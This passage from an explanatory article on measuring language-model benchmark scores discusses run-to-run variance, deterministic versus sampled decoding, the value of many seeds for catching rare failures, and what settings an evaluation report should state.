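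The strategies' scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at temperature 0.7, and in some cases more. The strategies ran on a model that OpenAI hosts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of rounding from the effects of other changes on the company's servers or randomness in the strategies.

### Is a repeatable run a better measurement?

Batch-invariant kernels and similar methods make it possible to repeat a run bit for bit, but the result is still one draw among equally valid configurations. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems in BF16, depending on the number of A100s and the batch size. Fixing the order of addition would make one of those scores repeatable, but it would not make that score more representative.

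Greedy decoding has a related drawback. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce variance, and gives an example with true-or-false questions whose pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so every pᵢ becomes 0 or 1. S falls to zero, but V rises to 1/4. The score from one run is exactly as uncertain as before, and repeating the run no longer reduces that uncertainty. Lowering the temperature can also shift the expected score. If the pᵢ are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, it rises from 67% to 75% for the same model.

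*Stochastic CHAOS* argues that deterministic inference should not be the default, because a single output leaves out most of the answers a language model could give. To test this, the researchers reworded questions from four language tasks and measured how much of its original accuracy each of 17 models kept. Claude kept 85% to 91% with sampling and 79% to 82% with greedy decoding. However, the sampled result was a majority vote over ten answers, while the greedy result was a single answer, so voting may account for some of the difference.

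The argument is stronger for rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer to 1% of requests of some kind, a single attempt misses it 99% of the time. A hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of finding it, and three hundred have a 95% chance.

None of this requires unpredictable software, because deterministic inference and greedy decoding are separate choices. A model run with batch-invariant kernels and a hundred different seeds writes a hundred sampled answers, and anyone with the same set-up can reproduce each of them. Repeatability also lets researchers isolate causes by deliberately varying one factor at a time, much as climate modellers do when they perturb the starting temperatures of an ensemble. *Stochastic CHAOS* itself accepts that deterministic modes are indispensable for debugging, regression testing and some reinforcement learning.

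Two repeatable scores can still differ by luck. Suppose a developer rewords a prompt and the score on AIME'24 rises from 13 to 16 correct answers, both exactly repeatable. The new wording caused the increase, but any rewording changes the text the model generates, and one that made the prompt no better could also have gained three questions. To find out whether the new wording is better, the developer still needs several seeds or many more questions.

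The best way to estimate a model's performance is therefore to do several sampled runs with recorded seeds on deterministic software. If computing time is limited, extra runs are more useful than bit-for-bit reproducibility. Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend several sampled runs with error bars where resources allow, and FP32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run.

### What to report

Evaluation settings can affect a score more than random error does. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B averaged 94.1% on MATH500 in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, but scored between 85.4% and 88.6% in Yuan and colleagues' BF16 runs on A100s. The questions were the same, and run-to-run noise is far too small to explain the gap. However, one group sampled and the other decoded greedily, and they used different prompts and evaluation software. If such settings aren't reported, a reader could mistake the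 gap for a difference between models.

A report of a benchmark score should state at least the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Precision | BF16, with any operations in FP32 or TF32 named |
| GPU type and count | Two A100s, with tensor parallelism |
| Batch settings | At most 32 requests at once, prefix caching off |
| Software version | Inference engine, attention library and evaluation program, each with its version number |
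| Token limit | 32,768 tokens, with the share of answers cut off |
| Prompt and decoding | Full prompt template, temperature 0.6, list of seeds |
| Number of runs | Ten, with the standard deviation between them |
| Interval | 95%, with the sources of error it covers |

People who test a model through a company's service cannot know the GPU or the batch, but they can report the model version, the dates of the runs and any configuration code that the company returns.

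The last item in the table needs care because two correct intervals for the same score can be very different. The ten AIME'24 runs average 52.3%, with a 95% interval of about 48% to 57% for a claim about those 30 problems and roughly 38% to 66% for a claim about competition problems of that kind in general.

When two systems are compared, the report should also give the difference between them with its own interval, calculated question by question. Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues (2026) do this in *MARO* for a system that answers questions from Korean policy reports. They generated every answer three times and compared the system with a simpler one on the same questions. On a scale from 0 to 2, the system scored 0.23 higher than the simpler one for completeness (interval 0.12 to 0.34) and 0.06 higher for correctness (interval −0.08 to 0.20). The difference in correctness became slightly negative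 when they changed what the grading model could see. With one run and one grading method, they could have reported that the system was more accurate.
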